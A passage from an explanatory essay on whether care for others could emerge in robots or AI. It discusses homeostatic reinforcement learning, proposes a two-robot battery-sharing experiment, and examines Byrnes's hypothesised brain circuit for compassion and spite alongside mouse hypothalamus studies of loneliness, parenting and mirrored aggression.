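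The study involved no robot and no second agent. The digits affect the network but have no needs of their own, so the network has nobody to help or neglect.

### From simulated bodies to a real robot

In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) trained a single agent to control its body's movements using only rewards computed from its internal state. They compared several ways of computing these rewards and found that the best was the fall in drive, the formula that Keramati and Gutkin use.

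*Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), by the same four researchers, develops this work, again in a simulation with a single agent. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) explains the main result. An agent can restore its energy only by getting food, and it has to move to get it. Coordinated whole-body movement therefore emerges as a side effect of regulating the internal state, without a reward for moving. The method also handled fairly rich inputs, including images, and produced continuous movements, whereas the food-sharing agents had a short list of actions.

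For hardware, the review cites *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis* (2024), a preprint by Yoshida, Hoshinori Kanazawa and Yasuo Kuniyoshi. *Development of the adaptive agent for homeostasis* (Yoshida, 2024), a report on Yoshida's research grant, presumably describes the same project. He used physical readings from inside a real robot as its interoception, and the robot's behaviour emerged from the goal of keeping those readings in balance. He claims this is a world first. The project involved a single robot regulating itself, with no partner to look after.

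The grant report also describes a simulated agent in an open-ended world that found food and built itself a shelter. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that care will emerge from need, because a simple homeostatic reward doesn't specify building. But an agent pursuing its own homeostasis has a reason to discover building, since a shelter protects its builder, while helping another agent often brings the helper no such benefit.

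Needs can even leave an agent unable to help. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) describes agents that earned reward for keeping their batteries near a set level and that used energy at different rates. The agent that used energy most slowly could have explored freely, but it stayed close to the charging stations because recharging right away earned the most reward. The agent that used energy fastest sometimes could not reach any station in time, and its rewards never stabilized. Neither would make a good rescuer, because the first would rarely be near a partner in trouble and the second would have no energy to spare.

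### Robots that already look after themselves

For purely practical reasons, some roboticists have given robots something like needs. Four-legged robots often overheat because walking concentrates heat in a few joint motors. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) fed the motors' temperatures into a robot's learned walking controller and added rewards for keeping them within limits. This approach is close to homeostatic reinforcement learning on real hardware.

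Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, got a similar benefit without letting the controller sense temperature. During steady walking, each motor's steady temperature depends on how hard and how fast it works, so a controller can learn a gait that keeps the motors cool without measuring their heat. They tested this controller on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, carrying 5 kg at 1 metre per second. With an ordinary learned controller, the robot overheated and shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. With the new controller, it walked for 174 minutes and 10.0 km until the battery ran out, and its hottest motor was 14 °C below the shutdown temperature.

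This robot protects its motors very well, but its controller has no interoception of what it protects them from. So a robot's careful treatment of its body doesn't show that it has a drive in the sense the vulnerability route requires. To establish that, we have to look at how it was trained and what it senses.

The gap between looking after oneself and looking after others is even wider, since none of the robots described above helps another robot or a person because of homeostatic coupling. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues cites a real robot as evidence that homeostatic learning works outside simulation, but for prosocial behaviour it cites only the simulated food-sharing study and names no robot that helps another. Yoshida led the work on both, so he was well placed to know of any robot that combined them by mid-2025.

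*Empathy for and From Embodied Robots* reviews how people react when a robot seems to empathise with them. A robot could get a warm reaction with a well-timed nod even if its reward function contained nothing about the person.

### An experiment with two robots

Work on closing this gap can start without tearable skin, using two robots like the Go2. Their batteries already run down and their motors overheat, so a drive can include both battery charge and motor temperature. One robot, the donor, could charge the other, its partner, through a cable. If connecting them proves too awkward, a shared charging station could credit the partner with energy and deduct it from the donor's next charge.

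The transfer has to leave the donor worse off. Suppose the donor loses 10 percentage points of charge and the partner gains 8, with the other 2 lost in the transfer. If the heat-aware Go2's battery drains evenly, the donor gives up about 17 minutes of loaded walking and the partner gains about 14. Each transfer therefore reduces the pair's total walking time, so giving is wasteful unless the partner needs the charge.

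A simple drive gives predictions that the experimenter can write down beforehand. Measure each robot's shortfall from a full battery in units of 10 points, and let its drive be the square of the shortfall. Add half of the partner's drive to the donor's own, as *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) and its successor did. Now put the partner at 30% charge:

- Receiving 8 points takes the partner's shortfall from 7 to 6.2 and its drive from 49 to 38.4. Half of that fall, about 5.3, counts towards the donor's drive.
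- A donor at 80% goes from a shortfall of 2 to 3, so its own drive rises from 4 to 9. That rise of 5 is less than 5.3, so it should give.
- A donor at 70% goes from a shortfall of 3 to 4, so its own drive rises from 9 to 16. That rise of 7 is more than 5.3, so it should keep its charge.

These predictions apply to a donor that plans only one step ahead, and one that plans further would have different cut-offs. The pattern has a parallel in animals. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozo and colleagues, which found that a shortage of energy hinders helping.

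The experimenter would then compare four kinds of donor:

| Donor | Own needs in its drive | Partner's needs in its drive | Report of partner's charge | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Yes | Yes | True | Gives when it can spare charge and the partner is low |
| Uncoupled | Yes | No | True | Keeps its charge |
| Misinformed | Yes | Yes | False | Responds to the report, whatever the partner's real charge |
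| Without needs | No | Yes | True | Gives even when its own battery is nearly empty |

In the main test, the partner should never be able to repay the donor. A homeostatic agent will accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain, just as the body runs a fever to help fight an infection, so a donor that expected repayment could give away charge for purely selfish reasons.

To misinform the donor, the experimenter would radio it a reading of 90% when the partner's charge was at 30%, and the reverse on other trials. A separate meter would record the true charge. If the donor gave equally often whatever the reading, something other than the partner's reported need would be causing it to help. The donor might, for example, have learned to give charge whenever another robot came near.

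The donor without needs is the control that the food-sharing experiments lacked. Its battery would still run down, and giving would still use up charge, but its own battery and motors would not count in its drive. It would have the same coupling weight as the coupled donor. Like an agent without needs in the food-sharing world, it should help more readily, but it may give away so much charge that it stops working and cannot help later in the day. The experimenter should therefore measure how long the partner keeps going over a whole day, as well as how often the donor gives.

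If the coupled donor did better over the day, its needs might have helped only by making it keep some charge in reserve. A further control would test this by giving the donor without needs a fixed rule, such as never donating when its own charge is below 75%. The coupled donor's cut-off falls as its partner's need grows, from about 79% when the partner is at 30% to about 71% when the partner is at 10%. If the fixed rule worked just as well, the robot's needs would only be a more complicated way to set a threshold.

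Motor heat can be used to test whether the donor can tell what its partner needs. An overheated partner has to rest, because extra charge will not cool its motors. The two controllers that Ségas and colleagues compared make it easy to create either problem in the same model of robot. Under load, the ordinary controller leads to overheating within about 20 minutes, while the heat-aware one lets the battery run down first. A donor whose drive includes its partner's heat should learn to give charge to the robot with the empty battery and withhold it from the hot one. A donor that gave charge to both would be responding to distress without working out how to relieve it.

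### What a real body adds

Testing the coupling on real robots would expose it to faults that a simulator leaves out. Battery gauges drift, radio messages go missing and plugs fail to connect. Near the cut-offs above, a gauge error of a few points would be enough to change the donor's decision. A donor that helped reliably in simulation might switch back and forth between helping and not helping, or keep trying to charge a partner through a broken cable.

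A simulator can reproduce the temperatures of a robot's motors quite well, so the donor could do most of its training in simulation. Ségas and colleagues fitted a thermal model to two runs of a single Go2 robot. The model predicted the temperatures of all twelve leg motors with an average error below 1 °C, including on other robots and with different gaits, loads and speeds.

Wear is harder to simulate. *A Survey on Soft Robot Adaptability* (2025) discusses how soft robots have to cope with ageing materials and manufacturing differences between robots. Such differences would be a good test of Yoshida and Man's method for reading a partner's hunger, which assumes that both agents express their internal states in the same way. Suppose a new robot learns from its own body that a slow walk means a low battery. If it then met an older robot that walked slowly because of worn joints, it would give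 the older robot charge that robot could not use.

When robots run on real batteries, physics also determines how much energy helping uses, and a robot that gives away charge has less left for walking. In a simulation, the programmer chooses how much energy a gift uses and may accidentally make generosity too easy.

But that loss affects the donor's choices only because its drive includes its own charge. If that charge is removed from the drive, as in the donor without needs, the robot will run itself flat, even though its battery is as real as before. The partner's need likewise affects the donor only because the designers put it in the drive. If the robots simply reproduced the simulated results, we could be more confident that coupling survives noise and wear, but we would know no more about whether vulnerability by itself leads to care.

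A variation on the experiment could address that question by leaving out the coupling and making each robot depend on the other, for instance by giving each a plug that fits only its partner's socket. Each would have to learn whether to keep the other running. If they learned to do so, it would support Christov-Moore and colleagues' claim that agents who depend on one another have reason to look after one another. The experimenters could then give each robot its own charger, let both go on learning, and see how long they continued to help each other.

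## A proposed brain circuit for compassion and spite

A donor robot receives its partner's charge level by radio, but people have to infer a friend's feelings from her face, her voice and what they know of her life. On Steven Byrnes's account, the brain areas that make these inferences are different from the ones that house the innate drives, such as the hypothalamus. If evolution made another person's pain matter to us, information about that pain must somehow reach the areas that house the drives.

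Byrnes published his answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He rewrote its middle sections in the spring of 2026, and the third version of the preprint came out that May. Byrnes based the paper on other people's findings about the brain, evolutionary reasoning and everyday experience, and ran no experiments himself.

### Concepts without labels

Suppose an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid, and it stings. An unlabelled pattern in your cortex has somehow triggered the right innate reaction. Byrnes calls the problem of explaining how this happens the symbol grounding problem.

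The genes can give a rough hint about what a pattern in the cortex concerns, because different regions handle different kinds of data. A pattern in one region probably concerns sounds, and a pattern in another probably concerns shapes. But hearing from Jun that Xiu finds you cute is very different from hearing that Fang does, even though both involve the same kinds of data.

Learning alone would not explain the connection, because a learning algorithm needs feedback on whether it was right, and the source of that feedback would still need explaining. Byrnes discusses this in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), a chapter of his introductory series. He admits that a sceptic could instead conclude that the cortex does not learn from scratch, which would largely remove the problem but would also mean giving up much of his theory.

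In the same chapter, Byrnes works through an easier case, imprinting in goslings. Goslings follow whatever suitable object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, usually their mother but occasionally something else, such as a boot. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector fires at anything roughly mother-like, and that each time it fires, a learning circuit adjusts to respond to what the gosling is seeing. After the critical period, the learning circuit stops changing permanently. It can now recognise the mother in detail, and innate circuits can use its output because the genes specified where that output would be. Byrnes offers this as a practice case and says he has not read the imprinting literature deeply. His theory of compassion uses the same ideas.

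### Four ingredients

The first ingredient is a set of innate detectors. Byrnes thinks the human brainstem has one for skittering spiders, which also fires at centipedes but not at a spider that sits still. Other detectors respond to conspecifics (members of the same species) by sight, sound, touch or smell. He is confident of this because nearly all animals treat their own kind differently from everything else, for example when they mate, fight or huddle. When a conspecific detector fires, it triggers the "social attention reflex", which Byrnes called the "thinking of a conspecific" flag until April 2026. The reflex draws your attention to the other person and, for a moment, away from your own body.

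A detector responds only to what is in front of you, but people also get nervous when someone tells them a spider is behind them. The second ingredient, the short-term predictor, is meant to explain this. It is a small learning circuit that receives activity from the cortex and corrections from the Steering Subsystem. Each time a real spider causes a jolt of arousal (bodily alertness), the predictor adjusts to produce more output the next time the cortex represents the same thing. The Steering Subsystem can act on this output alone, so eventually the word "spider" is enough to cause a real jolt. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend can set off the social attention reflex.

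One reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* objected that the predictor would attach fear to far too much. For example, someone who saw a spider land on an exercise bike in a dark basement might become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes had first replied that attention moves about ten times a second and would mostly be on the spider. Given the bike example, he accepted that the person would become slightly wary of exercise bikes, perhaps too slightly to notice. The wariness would build up if spiders kept jumping out of bikes and fade if they didn't. That is a reasonable account of how such a predictor would behave, but it would be hard to test for such a weak effect.

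The third ingredient is control over attention and over when a predictor learns. If you picture a dress while looking at a swamp, some visual areas of your cortex are more or less disconnected from your eyes. If something moves in the reeds, an innate reflex reconnects them. Byrnes thinks interoception works the same way. Your concepts of bodily feelings sometimes track your own body and sometimes represent something else, such as the feelings of a character in a novel.

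This makes it hard for a predictor to find the concept of, say, arousal among all your unlabelled concepts of feelings. When you attend to your own body, the concept and the real arousal occur together, so the predictor can learn the connection. But when you read about a furious hero, the concept of fury is active while your own body may be calm, and a predictor that kept learning would learn the wrong connection. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor always produces output but learns only when you are attending to your own body. He calls such a predictor an "interoceptive concept finder".

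With the fourth ingredient, the brain uses the concept finder to take brief readings of someone else's feelings:

1. Zoe walks in, and a detector sets off the social attention reflex.
2. Your attention goes to Zoe and leaves your own body for a fraction of a second.
3. Your concepts of feelings settle on whatever fits the rest of your thoughts, which are about Zoe. If she looks tense, the concept of tension becomes active.
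4. The concept finder, which learned from your own tension, produces its usual output.
5. A gate lets this output through only while the reflex is active, so the Steering Subsystem can treat it as information about Zoe.

The look on Zoe's face can activate the right concept because you have learned the connection from your own experience. You smile when you are pleased and notice yourself doing it, so you come to link smiling with being pleased. Later, seeing someone else smile activates the idea of being pleased.

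Yoshida and Man's self-decoder relies on the same principle, but in their simulation the programmers chose the data it learned from. A brain has no programmer, and Byrnes's proposal about learning rates describes how it could select the data itself.

These readings involve much less than what people usually mean by empathy. The thought of Zoe brings up the thought of stress, but you don't have to take her perspective or feel stressed yourself. The readings aren't kind in themselves either, because you also have to detect someone's happiness to envy it.

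Another reader doubted that the readings would work. The thought "she's happy" may resemble the thought "I'm happy", the reader argued, but neither is much like being happy, so innate responses to facial cues would make a more reliable link. Byrnes answered that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, which would be odd if those intuitions depended mainly on seeing faces. He also thinks people would consciously notice any facial movement that regularly triggered an innate reaction, as they notice spiders and sudden noises. This is a fair reply to a theory based on faces alone, but it doesn't rule out an innate response to tone of voice.

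### Why the brain would have to stop learning

The theory needs the rule about learning rates. In a 2023 essay that Byrnes quotes at length, Beren Millidge argued that empathy requires no special machinery. The brain has to learn which situations are rewarding, and it generalises from those it has encountered to similar ones. "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged" are similar, so some of the good feeling about the first should carry over to the second. On this view, empathy follows from the ability to generalise, and evolution has often had to reduce it, for example towards rivals.

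Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) by comparing tofu with feta. They look alike and you can eat both with a fork, but adults who have tasted both have a separate opinion of each, and don't like feta because they like tofu. Byrnes argued that a brain that can tell tofu from feta can also tell eating tofu from a friend eating it, since you taste the tofu and feel full only when you eat it yourself. The brain will therefore learn to value only your own eating.

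An example with invented numbers shows how fast this would happen. Suppose a baby's own hugs are worth 1, and at first she also expects a reward of 1 when she sees someone else getting a hug, but no reward arrives. If each disappointment removes a fifth of the mistaken expectation, it falls to 0.8 after one sighting, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten. If learning is switched off whenever she is thinking about someone else, it stays at 1. So Byrnes accepts that empathy may spill over in very early childhood, but thinks lasting empathy needs some specific mechanism to protect it from correction.

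The argument for a gate on learning is convincing for strong, frequent feelings but less so for weaker ones, as Byrnes's own example suggests. He still cringes a bit when he sees someone punched in the stomach. He explains that cringing for no reason does almost no harm, so the brain barely corrects it. If a flash in the corner of your eye means a blow one time in fifty, it is worth tensing up every time. He adds that he hardly ever sees a real punch and has largely stopped reacting to punches on television. By this account, some shared reactions can last for decades without a gate because the brain corrects them so slowly. The case for a gate therefore depends on reactions that are burdensome and common and still don't fade, such as a parent's distress at a child's crying.

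Other commenters proposed that people learn to be kind because kindness benefits them. A small child depends on others, so the child tends to do well when they do, and nearly everywhere people are nicer to those who are nice to them. In the comment thread *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, Byrnes answers that people drop habits as soon as they stop being useful. It was illegal and dangerous for him to drive throughout his childhood, but he started driving without a second thought when he was old enough. The same objection applies to Christov-Moore and colleagues' hope that care will grow out of mutual dependence. If Byrnes is right, two robots that learned to help each other only because they shared a charger would stop soon after each got its own.

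Matthew Barnett, whose views Byrnes had brought up, joined the thread and argued that people in well-run societies learn that they don't benefit from hurting others, and that they come to hold this as a moral principle, which they keep when circumstances change. Byrnes replied that using a bookmark is usually a good idea too, but nobody thinks it immoral not to use one. Barnett clarified that people moralise the rules that others teach them to see as moral, and noted that this fits with Byrnes's belief in an innate drive to adopt social norms. By the end, they disagreed more about how much innate drives explain than about whether such drives exist.

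Millidge's position is closer to Byrnes's than it first appears. In a reply that one commenter quotes, Millidge suggested that a brain region could check whether the spillover concerned a friend or an enemy and then supply a reward or punishment to match. Byrnes went on to propose nearly the same circuit.

### The circuit in pseudocode

Byrnes draws his circuit as a series of diagrams. Written as pseudocode, it comes to this:

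```
Inputs
  conspecific   yes while the social attention reflex is active, otherwise no
  feeling       how the other person seems to feel, from -1 (bad) to +1 (good)
  friend        above 0 for a friend, below 0 for an enemy
  arousal       how much seems to be at stake, from 0 to 1

if conspecific = no     reward = 0
else if friend > 0      reward = arousal × feeling
else if friend < 0      reward = -(arousal × feeling)
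```

The number ranges are only for illustration, since Byrnes gives none. He says the friend value sets the sign of the reaction and arousal scales it up or down. Multiplying the two is the simplest way to do both.

Suppose Nina works with Tom, whom she likes, and Carl, who has been taking credit for her work. Tom scalds his hand in the office kitchen. The reflex is active, Tom's apparent feeling is −0.8 and Nina's arousal is 0.5, so her reward is 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.4. She thinks of holding his hand under the cold tap and imagines his feeling rising to −0.2, which would raise her reward to −0.1. The plan appeals to her because it would make Tom feel better.

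If Carl scalds his hand just as badly, the sign flips and Nina's reward is +0.4. Helping him to the tap would lower it to +0.1. The circuit gives her a small pleasure in his accident and a reason to let his pain continue. She may well help him anyway, out of decency or because people are watching, but those motives would have to come from outside the circuit.

If the person at the kettle were her boss, whom she likes about as much as Tom, her arousal might be 1 and her reward −0.8. Byrnes added arousal for cases like this, where someone likes two people equally but has more at stake with one of them.

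The friend value and arousal together play the same role as the coupling weight in Yoshida and Man's simulations. That weight was fixed at 0.5, but the equivalent weight in Byrnes's circuit varies by person and by moment. It becomes negative for enemies, and in the simulations a negative weight would reward a Possessor for keeping its Partner hungry.

Whether the circuit produces kindness depends heavily on the friend value, the part Byrnes explains least. He leaves it to other social instincts, and suggests that one of them may shift someone's value towards "friend" whenever good things happen in that person's company, such as when they bring food. This instinct would make friends of useful people but do little for a stranger with nothing to offer, and most people might be in that position with a powerful AI that had the same circuit.

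Nina could also get rid of the −0.4 by walking out of the kitchen. A reader raised this problem, and Byrnes agreed that people do such things. Some who work with traumatised patients burn out and quit, and it is normal to stop seeing a friend who is always miserable. He finds it more puzzling that people ever *do* pay attention to a suffering friend, and he takes up that question in *Social drives 1* (2025), a follow-up to the 2024 sketch. But Byrnes argues that Nina can't simply decide to believe that Tom is fine, because her beliefs come from a learning process that optimises for accurate prediction, whether or not the results are pleasant. People can deceive themselves, but only indirectly and with mixed success. Asked why *wishing* to believe that a friend is happy doesn't itself produce the good feeling, Byrnes said the reason involved details of brain algorithms that he did not want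 to discuss publicly, so nobody else can check that part of the argument.

### Wanting to be liked

Byrnes had long thought that people have an innate drive to be liked and admired. Children want respect from a very early age, even when it gets them nothing. He would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help his career far more.

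Byrnes argues that the compassion circuit can also produce the drive to have other people pleased with *you*, without a separate circuit to detect when they are. The social attention reflex fires hardest when someone catches your eye, turns to face you or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. Suppose a friend smiles, with a feeling of +0.5. If she is across the room talking to someone else, your arousal might be 0.1 and your reward 0.05. If she is looking you in the eye, your arousal might be 0.8 and your reward 0.4. Over a lifetime of such rewards, you will learn to want smiles that are meant for you.

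One reader asked how the brainstem, which does not understand words, could know that Zoe was trying to get someone's attention. Byrnes replied that it doesn't have to know, because brains react to sounds that are loud, high-pitched or close, and Zoe has learned from experience which noises make people turn round.

If one circuit drives both compassion and the wish to be liked, people with a lot of one should presumably have a lot of the other. Byrnes doesn't think they do, and he explains the mismatch by differences in what triggers the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to people in the background but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. He suggests that many autistic people have the opposite pattern, noticing everyone around them but finding eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. They would end up with fairly typical compassion and a weaker wish to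 be admired. The explanation is ingenious, but with it Byrnes could accommodate almost any relation between the two drives that a survey found.

He used to think that we want to be admired by the people we admire. He now thinks we want admiration from anyone who makes an encounter feel important, including a boss we only mildly like. He changed his mind because he thinks the newer version fits everyday experience better.

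Small changes to the circuit can produce other drives. If it responds to signs of fear or submission instead of pleasure, it produces a drive to be feared, which Byrnes thinks motivates the pursuit of dominance.

### What could count against it

Byrnes is more confident in some parts of his proposal than in others. He calls the innate detectors and short-term predictors "rock-solid". The control of learning and the brief readings of others' feelings are newer, and he feels "pretty good" about them. The compassion and spite circuit, the wish to be liked and the drive to be feared are "much more new and speculative" and, he says, oversimplified at best. The parts he is surest of would explain a fear of spiders but not compassion, so anyone who hopes to give an AI concern for others needs the speculative parts.

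He believes in the brief readings partly because he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. This argument depends on how complete his list of alternatives is, and that list has changed. Earlier in 2024, in *Spatial attention as a "tell" for empathetic simulation?*, he proposed that the brainstem distinguishes your feelings from Zoe's by whether your attention is located inside your own body or where Zoe is standing. By September he had dropped this for a theory he liked much better, and he mentions no experiment in his note on the change.

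The most direct test would look for the cells that control the social attention reflex. Researchers would find an innate detector of conspecifics, such as the face detector, trace where its neurons send their signals, and study each destination. Existing methods allow this in laboratory animals, and complete wiring maps would make it much faster. The right cells should become active when the animal notices a conspecific by sight, sound or smell. They should also briefly reduce the influence of signals from the animal's own body on the cortex, which would distinguish them from cells that only respond to the presence of a conspecific.

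Failure to find the cells or the face detector at one site would not refute the theory until someone had searched the other possible sites. Byrnes guesses that the cells are in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, but they might be elsewhere in the hypothalamus or, less probably, in another part of the Steering Subsystem. He also isn't sure that the face detector is in the superior colliculus, the midbrain area where he would look first.

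The theory also requires at least two separate predictors of arousal, one that works from what you see and hear and another that works from your concepts of feelings. They should come apart when Zoe's effect on you differs from how she feels herself:

| | Zoe is calm | Zoe is stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Zoe is your tyrannical boss | Only the sight-and-sound predictor responds | Both respond |
| Zoe is harmless to you | Neither responds | Only the concept finder responds |

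To see this directly, researchers would have to record from both predictors within a fraction of a second. Byrnes would look for the first in the amygdala. He lists the medial prefrontal cortex, cingulate cortex, insula and others as candidates for the second, but says he really doesn't know. Disabling the concept finder should eliminate your reaction to Zoe's stress but leave your dread of her intact.

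A rougher version needs only an eye-tracker, since pupils widen with arousal within about a second. According to Byrnes, a brief reading of someone else's arousal does not raise your own. Your pupils should therefore widen for the boss, calm or not, while a harmless person's stress should make little immediate difference. If your pupils widened just as much for the stressed but harmless person, that would count against the theory without refuting it. Her stress might signal danger nearby, or the brief reading might have developed into ordinary empathy, in which Byrnes thinks your feelings do come to match the other person's.

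Byrnes's boldest claim is that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. If you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, your Steering Subsystem can't use that information because it has no concept of a saxophone. It does have its own signals for pain, warmth and goosebumps. Byrnes says the claim matches everyday experience. An innate reaction that changed with what another person could see, while her feelings stayed the same, would seem to refute it. People do react to being looked at, but the 2024 version of the theory explained this with a separate innate detector for eye contact. Byrnes could explain other apparent exceptions the same way, so to keep the claim testable he would need to say in advance which detectors exist.

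If the proposed circuit is right, people with low arousal responses, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion than other people do. Researchers could test this prediction this year with questionnaires and an eye-tracker. Byrnes mentions it in a footnote, says he hasn't checked it, and calls it "not a strong prediction" because so many other things affect both traits.

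A reader suggested that if real feelings keep the predictors accurate, someone who saw no human face for months should gradually lose the ability to share feelings and become something like a psychopath. Byrnes didn't accept this prediction. He answered that the concepts might drift far more slowly, and pointed out that adults can still understand memories from decades ago. His answer is sensible, but he doesn't say how long isolation would have to last before his theory predicts that empathy should fail.

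The circuit can also explain any of these reactions to someone's pain after the fact. If Nina is upset, she sees him as a friend. If she is pleased, she sees him as an enemy, if she is unmoved, her arousal was low, and if she leaves the room, she is avoiding an unpleasant thought. To prevent this, an experimenter would have to measure the friend value and the arousal before observing the reaction. Volunteers could play a game in which one partner treats them fairly and another cheats them, with large stakes for some pairs and small stakes for others. The experimenter would record how far each volunteer's pupils widened when the partner came in, and then let the volunteer pay a little to shorten or prolong that partner's time with a hand in ice water.

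Almost any theory predicts that people will be kinder to the fair partner than to the cheat. Byrnes's circuit also implies that higher arousal should make volunteers pay more both to spare the fair partner and to punish the cheat. If arousal increased kindness to the fair partner but had no effect on cruelty to the cheat, compassion and spite would probably not share a circuit of the kind he describes.

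## Social behaviour cells in the rodent brain

The cells in Byrnes's compassion circuit are still hypothetical, but neuroscientists have found cells in the mouse hypothalamus that drive parenting, fighting and the search for company. By switching these cells on and off in living mice and watching what the animals do, they test parts of the instinct route one cell group at a time.

The cells might produce fixed acts, which are innate movements that the right cue sets off whether or not they achieve anything. They might also support a learned goal of helping, in which case the animal would try another method if the usual one failed and would stop once the other animal was safe. Or they might make an animal distressed when its companion is distressed, so that it does whatever brings relief. These behaviours can look identical on video. Fixed acts would be of little use in an AI, which will face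 situations that evolution prepared no animal for.

### The need for company

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, studied how separation affects mice's need for company. The team, which included Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, housed adult sisters apart for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer the sisters had been apart, the more time they spent in contact during the first ten minutes. An hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days.

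To find the cells responsible, the researchers used a fluorescent protein that made neurons glow when active. They recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, through a thin lens in the brain. In six mice, one group of cells was active while the mouse was alone and fell silent when its sister returned. Another group did the reverse. Neither group responded this way to food, an unfamiliar female or a pup.

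Liu and colleagues used optogenetics, which controls chosen neurons with light, to test whether the cells cause changes in behaviour, since recordings alone can't establish this. They bred mice in which an injection given during isolation marked the cells active at the time, and only those cells then made a light-sensitive protein. When the researchers switched on these isolation cells in ten mice that already had plenty of company, the mice sought more contact. Stimulating the cells before a meeting also increased contact afterwards, and longer stimulation increased it more. Eight mice avoided a chamber in which the light came on, so the cells' activity is probably unpleasant. When the researchers switched the cells off in eight isolated mice before a reunion, the mice spent less time in contact than usual.

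The last step was to trace the cells' connections, using viruses that spread along or between neurons. One branch runs to the lateral habenula, which processes negative emotions. Stimulating that branch made mice avoid a chamber but did not make them more sociable. Another branch runs to an area that controls appetite, and stimulating that branch only made the mice eat less. Separate pathways therefore produce the unpleasantness of loneliness and the loss of appetite. The reunion cells also connect directly to the isolation cells. About 80% of the reunion cells are inhibitory, so they can quiet the isolation cells when company arrives.

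The evidence for the reunion cells is weaker. Activating them reduced contact in six isolated mice, as expected if they signal that the mouse has had enough, but silencing them in eight mice did not prolong contact. Liu and colleagues suggest that they marked too few of the cells, or that something else also produces satiety. Groups this small can easily miss a moderate effect. The team also used only females, because isolated males tend to fight or mate.

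Mice seem to recognise company mainly by touch. Sisters on either side of a perforated divider could hear and smell each other, yet after three days they were as eager for contact as mice that had lived alone. A soft cloth, on the other hand, worked quite well as a substitute. Isolated mice that ran 30 times through a cloth-lined tunnel spent less time in contact with their sisters afterwards, while running through a bare tunnel made no difference. Brushing against the cloth quieted more than 90% of the isolation cells. (This was in a strain that is very sensitive to isolation. A less sensitive strain showed no preference for the cloth.)

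The simplest reading is that the mouse wants contact, and nothing here suggests that it cares how its sister feels. This desire works so much like hunger that Keramati and Gutkin's formula would suit it, with contact in place of food. The cloth also shows a weakness in this kind of drive. The drive depends on touch, so something soft can partly satisfy it. An AI with a copied need for company might find an easier substitute for people, and a more capable AI would be better at finding one.

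The reunion cells are in the area where Byrnes would look for his social attention reflex. But they are poor candidates for it, because any member of the same species should trigger that reflex, and these cells responded more to a returning sister than to an unfamiliar female.

### Parenting cells and grown-up companions

Mouse mothers, fathers and virgin females look after pups, but virgin males usually attack them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) found a group of cells containing galanin, a signalling molecule, that become active when either sex cares for pups. Destroying these cells markedly impaired parental care. According to the review *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, stimulating the galanin cells with light stopped virgin males from attacking pups.

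Wu and colleagues also studied virgin males with a genetic fault in the system that detects pheromones. These males cared for pups instead of attacking them. So a virgin male already has what he needs for parenting, but a chemical signal normally makes him attack. Copying the care circuit without knowing what overrides it could therefore produce a system that is caring in some settings but lethal in others.

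Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (2018), found that the galanin cells coordinate the movement, motivation, hormones and social behaviour involved in parenting. HHMI, the institute that funds Dulac, reports that separate pools of these cells control separate functions, much as pools of neurons in the spinal cord control different muscles. A parent with such a circuit is motivated to reach its pups and has innate movements for dealing with them. A pup's smell and calls could be enough to start this sequence, without the parent knowing how the pup feels.

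The medial preoptic area also seems to affect how mice treat adults. In *Shared neural substrates of prosocial and parenting behaviors* (2026; abstract in Neuroscience News), Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues report that mice that are more parental also groom stressed adults more. The area can both increase and decrease this grooming. In a summary for a talk at Peking University, Sun describes the cells active in the two behaviours as "functionally interdependent" and suggests that care for offspring provided a basis for helping adults. Hong told UCLA Health that the shared circuits may shape empathy and cooperation.

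This is one of the most encouraging results for the instinct route, because an innate circuit for caring for one's young appears to extend to others in trouble. It also suggests a different starting point from Byrnes's, in which a designer might copy parental care and then broaden it to include others. However, a general urge to lick and groom would also explain some of these results. The findings are evidence of concern for others only if the cells' effect depends on the partner's stress.

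Experience also affects helping behaviour. *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* (2026) describes mice that lived alone from weaning, at 21 days old, until researchers tested them at 90 days. These mice sniffed stressed partners as much as other mice did, but did not groom them more than unstressed ones. They were evidently still interested in company, but may never have learned what a stressed mouse is like. If helping in mice depends this much on upbringing, AI developers would have to provide the right early experience as well as the right reward function.

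### Fighting and watching a fight

Animals can share hostile states as well as kind ones. *Hypothalamic neurons that mirror aggression* (2023), by Taehong Yang, Nirao Shah and colleagues, examines a brain area that Stanford Medicine (2023) calls the "rage center". According to Stanford Medicine's *Mirroring aggression*, the researchers recorded from two male mice while they fought and from a third male that watched through a transparent divider. Nearly the same set of neurons was active in fighters and spectators. The paper's abstract reports that individual neurons respond both to the mouse's own aggression and to aggression by others.

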